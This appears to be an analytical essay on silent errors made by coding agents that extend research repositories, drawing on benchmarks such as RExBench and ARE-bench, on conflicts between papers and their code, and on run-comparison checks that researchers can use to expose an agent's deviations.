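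Yet Edwards and colleagues report seeing no correct implementation outside the range. Fixed seeds may explain this. None of the five gold results can be more than 4/√5, or 1.79, standard deviations from their mean, so all five must be inside the range. A correct patch that runs with one of the same seeds and reproduces that gold result therefore has to pass. They fixed the seeds wherever they could, but don't say whether the agents' runs shared a seed with a gold run.

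Even if the range did reject 14% of correct results, the effect would be small. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed 20 times, so the benchmark would have counted about three other correct runs as wrong.

### More code runs, so more of it can be wrong

The table below covers the OpenHands agents without hints. The last three columns are calculated from the published results for each task.

| Model | Execution success | Final success | Finished but wrong, out of 60 | Share of finished runs that were wrong | Share of failures that were silent |
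|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% | 0% | 20 | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 8% | 17 | 77% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 27% | 11 | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 27% | 21 | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 33% | 21 | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 42% | 20–23 | 44–51% | 57–61% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are ranges because the published results contain an error. On the Instruction Tuning task, they list three correct results but no finished runs, which is impossible. The results with hints have the same problem. Subtracting the averages as published gives 17 silent failures, or 40% of finished runs. If the three runs did finish and were correct, 20 of 45 finished runs were wrong. If someone swapped the two columns, 23 of 45 were wrong.

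The results for the two Claude Sonnet models imply 11 and 21 silent failures, not 6 and 24. The 6 probably comes from an earlier, smaller experiment. A copy of the leaderboard from Edwards and colleagues lists three early runs of an OpenHands agent with a Claude model, each covering all twelve tasks. Of those 36 attempts, 15 finished and 9 were correct, so 6 finished but were incorrect.

The figure of 24 is harder to explain, since only 21 of Claude 4 Sonnet's attempts finished with a wrong result. In an analysis of the agents with Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, Edwards and colleagues also rated how hard 24 errors were to debug. If they examined three runs of each agent, the table implies about 25 errors (three fifths of 42). They may therefore have compared one agent's errors with two agents' errors, but this is a guess.

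With the corrected counts, silent failures still nearly doubled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet. But o1, the weakest model in the table, had 20, about as many as the strongest three. The number of silent failures doesn't rise steadily with capability.

The chance of a silent failure is the chance that the code runs multiplied by the chance that running code is wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is 0.45 × 0.41, or 18%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it is 0.68 × 0.51, or 35%. A better model usually writes code that runs more often, and that running code may be wrong less often, so silent failures can become either more or less common.

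The increase in silent failures between these two models came entirely from three tasks: CheckEval, Mission Impossible, and Reasoning or Reciting. On these tasks, code from the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet always failed visibly, without finishing, while code from the agent with Claude 4 Sonnet finished ten times and was wrong every time. On the other nine tasks, each agent had 11 silent failures, out of 27 finished runs for the older model and 31 for the newer one. So the newer model was no more likely to be silently wrong on tasks that both could run.

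That is still bad news for a researcher, because ten wrong numbers have replaced ten crashes. It also gives some support to the original claim, because a strong agent's failures are more likely to be silent. Silent failures made up between a quarter and a third of all failures for the three weakest models in the table, but about half or more for the three strongest.

A researcher with a finished result needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The share of finished results that were wrong fell from 100% for o1 to 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then was somewhat higher for the three newer models. The later differences could easily be due to chance, because there are only twelve tasks and an agent's five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

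The errors that caused visible failures changed too. Across all hint levels, the OpenHands agent with o1 had 39 runs with a Python syntax or indentation error and 15 with an empty patch. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it had no such Python errors and four empty patches. These mistakes are hard to miss, so when an agent stops making them, a larger share of its remaining failures will be silent even if it makes no new mistakes.

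The choice of framework mattered as much as the model. Of the 25 runs GPT-5 finished in aider, 24 (96%) were wrong, compared with 57% in OpenHands. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the shares were 74% in aider and 51% in OpenHands. Only OpenHands lets the agent explore the code as it works, and this seems to have made finished runs more likely to be correct, although the frameworks also differ in other ways.

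### The tasks on which runs were silently wrong

The next table combines results from four OpenHands agents, which run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Together they made 20 attempts at each task without hints.

| Task | Requested change | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Represent the board differently in the probe | 20 | 20 |
| COGS | Train without early stopping | 19 | 18 |
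| Explain then Translate | Measure problem difficulty by cyclomatic complexity | 19 | 14 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Study how the algorithm fails on another model | 17 | 8 |
| WinoDict | Use real words instead of invented ones | 14 | 7 |
| Instruction Tuning | Apply a rule-based method to another model | 6–9 | 4–7 |
| Mission Impossible | Compare ordinary English with altered English | 10 | 2 |
| Re-reading | Test the prompt on multi-step arithmetic | 14 | 1 |
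| CheckEval | Learn a weight for each question in an automatic grader | 14 | 0 |
| Reasoning or Reciting | Repeat the experiments with an open model | 9 | 0 |
| VariErr-NLI | Train a model to categorise annotations | 5 | 0 |
| Entity Tracking | Evaluate a model that also handles images | 0 | 0 |

Finished runs were almost always correct on Othello and COGS and almost always wrong on CheckEval and Re-reading. An average wrong share of around 50% therefore describes few individual tasks, and a researcher can't use it to judge how much to trust a particular result.

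Stronger agents don't do better on every task. On Entity Tracking without hints, none of the four stronger agents produced code that finished, but the agent with o4-mini finished all five attempts and got two right.

All 53 runs that finished on Reasoning or Reciting, across both frameworks and all hint levels, got the wrong result. The task may be hard, but it could also have a fault. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) audited difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task failed correct solutions because it required exact log message wording that the instruction never mentioned. If a *RExBench* instruction left out a detail that affects the result, a correct patch would look like a silent deviation.

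Edwards and colleagues say they observed no such cases, and several authors revised each instruction to remove ambiguity. Leaving out *Reasoning or Reciting* would also lower the wrong share only slightly, from 51% to 47% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 57% to 52% for GPT-5.

Edwards and colleagues traced silent failures in detail only for the agents with these two models. Logic errors in the implementation outnumbered value errors by about two to one. A value error might be a wrong hyper-parameter, a wrong path or a valid index that picks the wrong list item. Value errors should be easier for a reviewer to check, provided the instruction or the paper gives the right value.

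Edwards and colleagues rated 16 of the 24 errors as easy to debug, four as medium because the logic needed changing in one place, and four as hard because they needed a broader revision. These ratings reflect how hard an error is to fix once someone has found it. Finding it could be much harder, and the researchers note that even the experts who wrote the gold solutions could not always trace the cause.

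Edwards and colleagues also tested what makes an extension difficult, using a regression with four predictors: the number of lines changed in the gold solution, the number of files in the repository, the repository's popularity on GitHub and the paper's citations. Success fell as the gold solution changed more lines (β = −0.038, p < 0.01). They don't state the units, but if this is a logistic regression on single lines, each extra line cuts the odds of success by about 4%, and 20 extra lines cut them by about half.

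Repository size and citations had no significant effect, and popularity had a significant but negligible one. This is mild evidence that a large amount of inherited code isn't a problem in itself, though twelve repositories are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The regression accounted for differences between models but not for other differences between tasks, so it treats repeated attempts at one task as separate evidence about patch length. The p-value for patch length therefore probably overstates how certain the result is.

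The regression predicts success and doesn't directly predict whether a failure is silent. The complexity of the change doesn't seem to determine whether a failure is silent either. Agents failed silently on both CheckEval, whose gold solution added far more branching than any other, and Re-reading, whose gold solution added almost none.

### Hints about where to look

Edwards and colleagues repeated the experiment with two levels of hints. The first gave the agent locations, such as the name of the function to edit or a pointer to the README for a description of the settings. The second added a step-by-step guide to the gold solution. Each cell below gives the number of correct runs out of 60 for the OpenHands agents and, in brackets, the share of finished runs that were wrong.

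| Model | No hints | Where to look | Step-by-step guide as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0 (100%) | 5 (75%) | 2 (91%) |
| o4-mini | 5 (77%) | 13 (41%) | 8 (72%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 (41%) | 24 (25%) | 21 (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 16 (57%) | 22 (42%) | 26 (38%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 (51%) | 26 (37%) | 26 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22–25 (44–51%) | 35–37 (26–30%) | 30 (39%) |

Hints about where to look made finished runs more reliable for all six models. This fits the idea that many silent deviations begin when an agent misses relevant code. The hints also included some details that were hard to find in the repository or the paper, so the agent had less to find on its own.

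The step-by-step guide helped less than Edwards and colleagues expected. For five of the six models, a larger share of finished runs were wrong with the guide than with the simpler hints. With Claude 4 Sonnet, six more runs finished, but the number of correct runs did not rise. The guide apparently helped the agent write a complete program without helping it get the details right.

The clearest case is Othello with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent succeeded in all five runs without hints and in all five with simpler hints. When it received a step-by-step guide that specified a particular helper function, all five runs finished with a wrong result. Edwards and colleagues found that the agent could write the function's logic itself but couldn't use the function correctly. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded every time with the same guide, so the hint wasn't misleading. Telling an agent to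 reuse a function can therefore make its work less faithful if the agent doesn't understand how the function works.

### Newer agents in unfinished projects

Only one later set of *RExBench* runs seems to be public. It comes from a version of the benchmark for Harbor, a system for running many agent benchmarks in a common format. This version contains only two tasks, Othello and COGS, which were already the easiest. Edwards and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands three times on each task. The agent succeeded every time on Othello. On COGS, it succeeded in all three runs in Harbor and two of three on the original system.

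*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) tested much newer models in November 2026. Its 75 tasks are requests taken from different points in working sessions between researchers and coding agents. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the researchers' files as they were at that moment, including failed attempts and outdated versions. About two thirds of the tasks contain files that an agent wrote earlier in the session.

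A checklist of about 16 items per task covers both the new request and what the agent must preserve. A language model judges each item, and a run succeeds only if every item passes. Each agent attempted every task three times, for 225 runs in all. A separate completeness score is the share of runs that met every checklist item about completeness. The last column below is calculated from the success rate and the completeness score.

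| Model | Passed every item | Complete | Share of complete deliveries that failed another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.2% | 83.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 82.7% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 79.1% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 80.4% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.0% | 76.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 72.0% | 64% |

In these results, stronger agents don't fail more silently. The closest match here to a run that finishes with a wrong result is a complete delivery with a fault elsewhere. Such deliveries fell from 104 of the 225 runs for the weakest model to 38 for the strongest. They made up 50% of failures for GPT-6.1-Sol, compared with 62% to 72% for the other models.

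The match is approximate, because a complete delivery can contain code that crashes, and an incomplete one may not look incomplete to the researcher. Many of the tasks also involve surveys, experiment plans or papers instead of code. On the 32 tasks with checklist items about code, GPT-6.1-Sol passed all of those items in 85% of attempts and Qwen3.8-27B in 59%. On the 33 tasks with items about running and repairing experiments, the figures were 77% and 39%.

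The two benchmarks' results could both be correct. When agents often write code that doesn't run, progress turns some crashes into wrong results, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Once most code runs, further progress mainly turns wrong results into right ones. Silent failures would then rise at first and later fall. This is a hypothesis, since no study has followed the same tasks through both stages. The agents in ARE-bench were also able to run and test their code, which might explain part of the difference.

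Completeness varied far less between models than correctness did, so a researcher who checks only for completeness will struggle to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one. Lin and colleagues show this more directly for three models by counting only some of the checklist items. A narrower set covers what the request says to deliver and general professional standards, and a wider set adds requirements from earlier decisions and the project's own files.

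| Model | Narrower set | With earlier decisions and project files |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

The three models look equally good until the check includes inherited requirements. Adding items will always lower a strict pass rate, so the drop alone doesn't prove that inherited requirements are harder to meet. But about half of these models' failed runs passed the narrower check and broke at least one inherited requirement. A researcher who checked the work only against the latest request would have accepted those runs. Lin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the two strongest models.

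### A repair that trains the wrong method

One ARE-bench task involves CylindFormer, a method that works out where a camera was by matching its photographs to a three-dimensional scan. The official repository held only a README, so the code had been written from the paper earlier in the session. One part of the loss was stuck at zero, and each training step took about 28 seconds. The agent had to fix both problems and continue training without departing from the paper.

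Lin and colleagues compare two attempts in which training resumed, the loss was no longer zero and the model's weights changed. One passed all 20 checklist items, and the other failed four.

In one of the four failures, the agent changed how the loss measures the distance between image features and scan features. The paper uses the ordinary distance, but the agent squared it and left the margins unchanged. A margin is the distance at which the loss stops pushing a pair apart. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a non-matching pair is at distance 0.6. The original loss no longer pushes the pair apart, but the altered loss does, because the squared distance is 0.36, which is below the margin. The program trains without raising an error, but it optimizes a different objective.

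Another item failed because a second part of the loss reused the same faulty expressions. The remaining two failed because the agent clipped some coordinates to the edge of the image grid and replaced two separate overlap tests with one. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether these changes reduced the final accuracy. They also don't name the model used in either attempt, so the two attempts provide no evidence about the effect of capability.

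In another attempt at the same task, the agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept the name of the KPConv component but removed its defining operation, which combines information from neighbouring points in a scan. The agent's version processed each point on its own. A reviewer who looked only at the names in the code would have thought KPConv was there.

The code in this workspace was unfinished and already faulty, unlike the working repositories in *RExBench*. To be faithful, the agent had to decide which parts of the inherited code followed the paper, rather than leave it all unchanged. Most ongoing research projects probably look more like this one.

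### How far the newer results can be trusted

The judge in ARE-bench was a language model, GLM-5.3, and the strict pass rate magnifies its mistakes. If it wrongly failed 1% of items at random, about 15% of perfect deliveries would fail. Lin and colleagues had two other models judge 9,874 of the same items, and they agreed on 92.8%. In nearly all the disagreements, the same judge was stricter, failing 648 items that the other passed. On a subset of 20 tasks, changing the judge left GPT-6.1-Sol in first place and mostly moved models by one position. The ranking seems more reliable than the exact pass rates. Lin and colleagues have not yet collected independent human judgements.

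GPT-6.1-Sol ran in a different framework, Codex, while the other six models used Claude Code. Part of its lead could come from the framework, as the gap between aider and OpenHands suggests. But among those six, faults in complete deliveries were also less common in models with higher overall pass rates.

Results from a broader set of hard tasks are more mixed. Harbor analysed 1,232 genuine failures on Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 difficult agent tasks from 29 benchmarks. In 444 the agent ran out of time or tokens, and in the other 788 it gave a wrong answer. Timeouts are visible failures, and stronger models did not always have fewer of them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 timed out on about 11% of tasks and the open-weight models on 31% to 46%, but Claude Opus 4.8 timed out on 32%. The time limits were based on the fastest model's running time, so a slow but capable agent fails visibly more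 often than a quick one. Few of these tasks involve research code.

None of the newer results repeat the *RExBench* comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, is the newest model with published results on all twelve extensions. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, every Gemini model, and the OpenAI models after GPT-5 (including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol) haven't been tested on *RExBench*. ARE-bench covers Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol but doesn't report how often their code ran and gave a wrong result.

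## When the repository and its paper disagree

Edwards and colleagues told their agents to leave the rest of the code alone, which is good advice if the repository is sound. But if the code departs from the paper, an agent that follows this advice carries the discrepancy into the new result. A reviewer won't find it in the patch, because the agent never touched the lines responsible. If the agent instead corrects the code, it changes the control condition, so the published numbers no longer work as a baseline.

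COGS, one of the twelve *RExBench* tasks, shows how much can depend on one inherited setting. The paper states the setting, so the paper and code don't strictly disagree, but the setting was a poor choice for the question the experiment was meant to answer.

### A stopping rule that decided a result

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether neural networks can interpret familiar words and structures in new combinations. A model learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what. In training, for example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and in the generalisation test it appears as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). All the networks scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training. On the new combinations, a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had the best average score, 35%. Kim and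 Linzen concluded that higher scores would require a network with a stronger built-in bias toward sentence structure.

Their program checked the model every 500 training steps on held-out sentences and stopped after five checks without improvement. These sentences resembled the training data, so any reasonable model soon got nearly all of them right. The rule then ended training even if the model was still improving on new combinations.

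In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised accuracy on the new combinations from 35% to 65% just by switching off early stopping in the original code. They reached 81% by also changing how the model scales its representations of words and positions, fixing the learning rate and removing label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions. Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences was 100% with good or bad settings, so the usual validation score did not show the difference.

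*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) supports this result. Training until the model fully learned the training set always raised average generalisation on COGS and on SCAN, a similar test, though the model did better on some parts of SCAN with early stopping.

An inherited setting like this can determine the outcome of an experiment meant to test something else. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new architecture in the COGS repository. In the table below, the old model's scores are real and the new model's are invented.

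| How the agent trains the models | Old model | New model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with early stopping, as inherited | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| Both without early stopping | 65% | 66% | 1 point |
| Only the new model without it | 35% | 66% | 31 points |

In the top row, the new architecture's advantage may only mean that it learns the new combinations faster, before the rule ends training. The comparison looks fair because both models follow the same rule, and the agent has done exactly what the researcher asked. In the bottom row, the agent has corrected the flaw only in its own run and compared the result with the published number, which makes the error worse. Only the middle row shows that the architecture makes almost no difference, and to get that result the agent has to change the baseline.

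Even an unmodified baseline can be misleading. Csordás and colleagues found that the version with early stopping was sensitive to the random seed and the type of GPU. Changing the seed in the official repository from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

The original conclusion may still be partly right. Three of the 21 kinds of generalisation in COGS involve new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting, and the others mostly put familiar words into new roles. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) recounts that later Transformers, some with up to 32 layers, still scored near 0% on the structural cases. A model that failed all three and got everything else right would score 18/21, or 86%, so an overall score of 81% is compatible with almost complete failure on structure. Early stopping made the networks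 look much worse overall than they were, but they may still need a stronger structural bias for those three cases.

In the *RExBench* task, agents had to remove early stopping, and the stronger ones nearly always did. Csordás and colleagues had already found the flaw, so the task doesn't test whether an agent would notice it. If the researcher had asked for a different change and told the agent to leave everything else as it was, a faithful agent would have kept the stopping rule.

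### Where papers and code differ

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected cases where a paper and its code conflict. They searched 10,636 GitHub issues and 171 papers on attempts to reproduce earlier work. They used language models to pick out candidates, filtered these by hand, and had two models check the rest against the paper and code. This left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. A few of the repositories were reimplementations by other people, which a researcher might also inherit.

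The shares for the two kinds of omission below are calculated from the published breakdown by source.

| Type | Meaning | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | 55% |
| Paper omission | The code has an important step that the paper leaves out | 32% |
| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | 13% |

About half of the discrepancies concerned the core algorithm or the loss. In one, the paper describes a network that multiplies its internal features by one learned number and adds another. The code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so multiplication can shrink a feature but never enlarge it. An agent that extends this repository will test its idea on the restricted network and will probably not edit the line that restricts it.

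Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out ordinary bugs, as well as default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can set the right value. This is reasonable for judging whether the authors released what they described, but an agent that uses the defaults still runs the wrong experiment. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to package research code so that others can rerun it, gives an example in which the learning rate is 10⁻⁴ in the paper and 10⁻³ in the code.

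It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. For 20 papers in the *SciCoQA* collection, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' additional findings by hand and ended up with 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. But the collection only includes papers with at least one known discrepancy, so a typical paper may have fewer. The *ReproBridge* agents worked on 36 papers from a random sample of highlighted papers at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, and recorded 238 contradictions involving 669 measurements. Nobody validated these findings by hand or measured how much the contradictions changed the results.

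The problem also occurs outside machine learning. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) paired sentences about methods with code functions in 44 bioinformatics projects and found that consistency varied widely between projects. Its automated check tests whether the text and code correspond, not whether either is correct.

### How well models detect a conflict

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The researchers also checked reports that matched no known discrepancy and found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were valid. A discrepancy that one of these models reports is therefore usually worth investigating, but a report of none is weak evidence that the paper and code agree.

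Paper omissions, steps that appear in the code but not in the paper, were the hardest to find. A model can check the code for each step in the paper, but this won't reveal steps the paper leaves out. The model also has to decide whether an omitted step matters or is routine engineering that papers normally leave out. Most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, perhaps because they had seen the older ones in training.

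The more recent *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the same dataset, using GPT-5.4. A single copy of the model found 58.7% of the discrepancies, and 91.5% of the reports that counted toward its score were correct. Several copies searching both from paper to code and from code to paper found 75.0%, but only 74.2% of their counted reports were correct. These percentages fit 54 correct and 5 false reports for the single copy, and 69 correct and 24 false for the group, which would mean the group found 15 more discrepancies but raised 19 more false alarms.

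The full *Dude* system adds filters and rechecks disputed claims to reduce false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it improved recall, the share of known discrepancies found, by up to 22.8% over simpler methods. They graded the answers with a different model than Baumgärtner and Gurevych used, so the gain since that earlier study is only approximate.

All these models had instructions to look for discrepancies. An agent implementing an extension usually has no such instructions and may read only the files it expects to change, so it would probably notice fewer discrepancies.

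### Why benchmarks rarely contain the problem

A benchmark needs a standard of success, and an expert can't write a clear gold solution if the paper and code imply different experiments. Benchmark builders therefore have a good reason to choose repositories that match their papers.

*RExBench* required the original trends relevant to an extension to replicate. If neither the paper nor the README explained a necessary setting, Edwards and colleagues put it in the instruction, which fills some gaps before the agent starts. But replication only checks that the code gives the published numbers. If those numbers came from that code, they can replicate even when the paper describes the method wrongly. Replication also doesn't test whether a setting suits the question, so COGS could qualify with its stopping rule unchanged.

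Yan and colleagues screened for agreement more directly when building *LMR-BENCH*. They looked for official, up-to-date repositories with most issues resolved, excluded any with errors the annotators couldn't fix, and made sure each function agreed with the paper before masking it. This screening would tend to remove the repositories where conflicts are easiest to find, since 42 of the 92 real discrepancies in *SciCoQA* came from GitHub issues.

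*ReproBridge* gives an idea of how much such a filter removes. Human reproducers, who could use coding agents, attempted 1,463 measurements and followed the paper's set-up where it conflicted with the code. Their results were compatible with the published score for 70.3% of the measurements, and only those entered the benchmark. Another 12.5% ran but gave an incompatible number, and the rest didn't run because of missing files, faulty code or limits on computing and access. The filter therefore removed about 15% of the measurements that ran. Some of those mismatches may have causes other than a conflict between paper and code, but a conflict large enough to change the score would tend to be among them.

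In a repository screened to match its paper, an agent that preserves the code also follows the paper, so its score is little evidence of which it would follow if the two disagreed. The screening probably also makes inherited code look more helpful than it is in ordinary projects. The AutoExperiment agents could restore a single function about as well without the paper as with it, but those repositories were chosen because they closely matched their papers. When a repository departs from its paper, an agent without the paper may have no way to know what the authors reported doing.

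### Following the code, following the paper or running both

An agent that finds a conflict can follow the code. The published numbers probably came from that code or an earlier version of it, so the new result stays comparable with them and with later work that used the same repository. The agent also keeps steps that the paper leaves out, which the method may depend on. But the result then applies to what the code does, and if the researcher describes the experiment by citing the paper, readers will think the agent tested a different method.

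Wang and colleagues chose the opposite rule for *ReproBridge*, in which the agent follows the paper's set-up over the repository's and flags the discrepancy. This makes sense for a reproduction, which tests whether the experiment in the paper gives the reported result. It also suits a researcher who wants to build on the published idea and doesn't mind which implementation is used.

The paper can be less accurate than the repository. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that authors simplify their text for readability and sometimes change the code or experiments without updating the manuscript. An agent that changes the code to match the paper also needs to rerun the baseline with the same change.

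The safest option is to report the conflict and run both versions. For a single conflict, this takes four runs, because the old and new methods must each be run under the code's setting and the paper's. If the new method outperforms the old one by a similar margin under both settings, the conclusion holds whichever source is right. If it outperforms the old one under only one setting, as in the COGS illustration, the gain depends on that setting.

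Total run time rises quickly with the number of conflicts. The gold solution for COGS takes about five hours, so four runs of that length would take 20. Six independent conflicts produce 64 combinations of settings, and testing the old and new methods under each would take 128 runs. A sensible compromise is to keep the inherited code for the main experiment, run both versions only for conflicts that could affect the requested comparison, and list the others for the researcher. The stopping rule in COGS would be worth running both ways because it determines how long each model trains.

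A written record can also help whoever uses the code next. In *ReproBridge*, agents prepared packages that included a guide to each conflict and how they had resolved it. Other agents then reproduced 92.6% of the measurements with these packages, compared with 76.4% with the original code. The guide explains only part of this improvement, because the packages also contained repaired code and a software environment set-up, and removing either one hurt results most.

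None of these policies helps with a conflict that the agent doesn't notice. If the conflict is in code that the agent has no reason to edit, the agent will follow the code by default, even if it was told to follow the paper.

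## Whether comparison with the original code exposes a deviation

The researcher can run the original code and see what changed, which is the best reply to the worry that existing code hides an agent's deviations. But a single baseline run uses only part of this advantage, because if the score changes, the researcher can't tell whether the requested change caused it or something else the agent did.

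### A check with three runs

A third run helps to separate the effect of the requested change from the effects of any other edits. The researcher asks the agent to put the requested change behind an option that is off by default, then runs the original code, the patched code with the option off, and the patched code with the option on, using the same data, seeds and machine. Comparing the first two runs tests whether the agent left everything else as it was, and comparing the last two tests whether the requested change does anything. This procedure is based on ordinary testing practice and doesn't come from a study.

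Suppose the original code answers 712 of 1,000 test questions correctly, or 71.2%.

| Original | Option off | Option on | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 | The edit has no effect, or the new method really makes no difference |
| 71.2 | 69.8 | Any score | The agent changed something outside the option |
| 71.2 | 71.2 | 74.0 | The change is faithful, or it is wrong in a way that raises the score |

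In the first row, the researcher can't tell a broken edit from a true null result by the score alone, but often can by comparing individual answers. A new method that makes no overall difference will usually still fix some answers and break others, say 15 of each, which leaves the total at 712. If all 1,000 answers are unchanged, the new code probably never affected the model. The researcher can also give the new setting an absurd value. If the program still scores 71.2%, something elsewhere in the repository may be overriding the setting, as the shell script did in the early-stopping example.

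The second row suggests over-editing only if the seeds are fixed. The run with the option off should then usually match the original exactly, so even a small difference needs an explanation, though the cause can be harmless. For instance, the agent's code might create an extra network layer anyway. Setting the layer's random starting weights uses up some of the program's random numbers, which shifts every later random choice, as if the researcher had changed the seed.

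Running both versions with several seeds shows whether chance could explain the gap. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each version reduces that standard deviation to 0.8 × √(2/5), or about 0.5 points, and a gap of 1.4 points is then unlikely to be chance.

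If the agent did over-edit, the new method's measured gain depends on the baseline. For example, if the on run scores 72.6%, the gain is 1.4 points over the original code and 2.8 over the off run. The second figure is fairer because both runs contain the unrequested change, but it comes from an experiment nobody asked for. Undoing the change and repeating the runs would be better.

The third row is the least informative. An agent might install a new optimizer and also double the number of passes over the training data. If it doubles them in a shared settings file, the run with the new option off also improves on the original, which exposes the change. If it doubles them only when the new option is on, the run with the option off matches the original, and the gain from the extra training is wrongly attributed to the optimizer.

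A fourth run can sometimes catch this, because many new methods include the old one as a special case. For example, a loss that adds a weighted penalty for long answers should equal the old loss when the weight is zero. With the option on and the weight at zero, the program should score 71.2% again, and doubled training would show up as a different score. This run doesn't test the penalty formula, because the penalty is multiplied by zero.

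The off run can also match without testing the agent's changes. An agent may copy the training script to a new file and edit the copy instead of the original. The off run then executes the untouched original, so it must match regardless of what the agent did to the copy. The researcher would need to compare the two files line by line.

The extra runs are often practical. Edwards and colleagues estimate that the gold solutions for six of the twelve *RExBench* tasks run in half an hour or less, and that all twelve together take about 25 hours. If the original experiments take as long, three runs of every task would need about three days of machine time.

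Any flaw in the original code affects all three runs equally. A stopping rule like the one in COGS would therefore pass the check.

### What the check would find in RExBench

Nobody has run this check on the *RExBench* patches, but the descriptions of the traced errors are detailed enough to predict most of the results.

| Deviation | Original compared with off | Off compared with on | Exposed? |
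|---|---|---|---|
| A default of 0.0 replaces every complexity score | Same | Same | Yes |
| The original parse tree replaces every altered one | Same | Same | Yes |
| The original parse tree replaces some of the altered ones | Same | Different | Probably not |
| An edited metadata field enters the model's input | Different | Same or different | Yes, if the runs include the affected setting |
| The program saves its output to a new path | Score missing or out of date | Score missing or out of date | Yes, if the output folder was empty at the start |
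| The new code uses the wrong logic | Same | Usually different | No |

The first two cases would look like a null result, so the researcher would still have to compare individual outputs or look at a few of the altered sentences.

A fallback that affects only some inputs is harder to catch. In the earlier WinoDict example, where the code kept the invented word in 40% of sentences, the answers for those sentences would be identical in the off and on runs. But many answers for the other sentences would also be identical, so nothing would prompt the researcher to look.

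A changed output path could invalidate the check. If the scoring script keeps reading an old results file, all three runs score 71.2% and the edit appears to have no effect. Emptying the output folder before each run removes the old file, so the script fails visibly instead.

The last row shows the most serious gap, because logic errors made up about two thirds of the silent deviations that Edwards and colleagues classified. The check catches a logic error only if the error leaves the output unchanged or alters the old behaviour.

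A small hand calculation may expose wrong logic better than a comparison with the original code. In one error from *LMR-BENCH*, the agent's DPO loss divided by β instead of multiplying by it. With β = 0.1 and h = 1, the correct loss is −log σ(0.1), or about 0.64, while the agent's version gives −log σ(10), or about 0.00005. This check takes a minute and requires no training run, but the researcher has to understand the formula without relying on the agent.

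### How much a matching result proves

Software migration offers some evidence on how often agents fail each half of the check. In a migration, an agent moves a whole program to another language or set of tools without changing what the program does. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) set 20 such tasks and recorded 130,118 outputs from the original programs as fixed checks. An agent that returns the repository unchanged passes all of these checks, a weakness that Hong and colleagues call blindness, so they also had a model audit whether the migration had happened.

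Of 520 runs by eight recent models, 118 passed every fixed check, but 30 of those had failed the audit, so 88 runs passed both stages. The opposite failure was more common, with 252 runs completing the migration but breaking at least one check.

Five of the 30 did rewrite a C program in Rust, almost statement by statement, and failed the audit only because the Rust code kept the original's manual memory management. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 90% of a sample of 156 runs, and the audit was stricter in most of the disagreements.

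Hong and colleagues then gave the original and migrated programs to six other coding agents, the verifiers, which had an hour each to find a difference. A verifier could reject a migration only by submitting a test that passed on the original program and failed on the migrated one. The verifiers produced such a test in 60 of the 88 runs, taking a median of 17 minutes when they succeeded. In one case, the original program accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, but the migrated program read the same text as an ordinary string.

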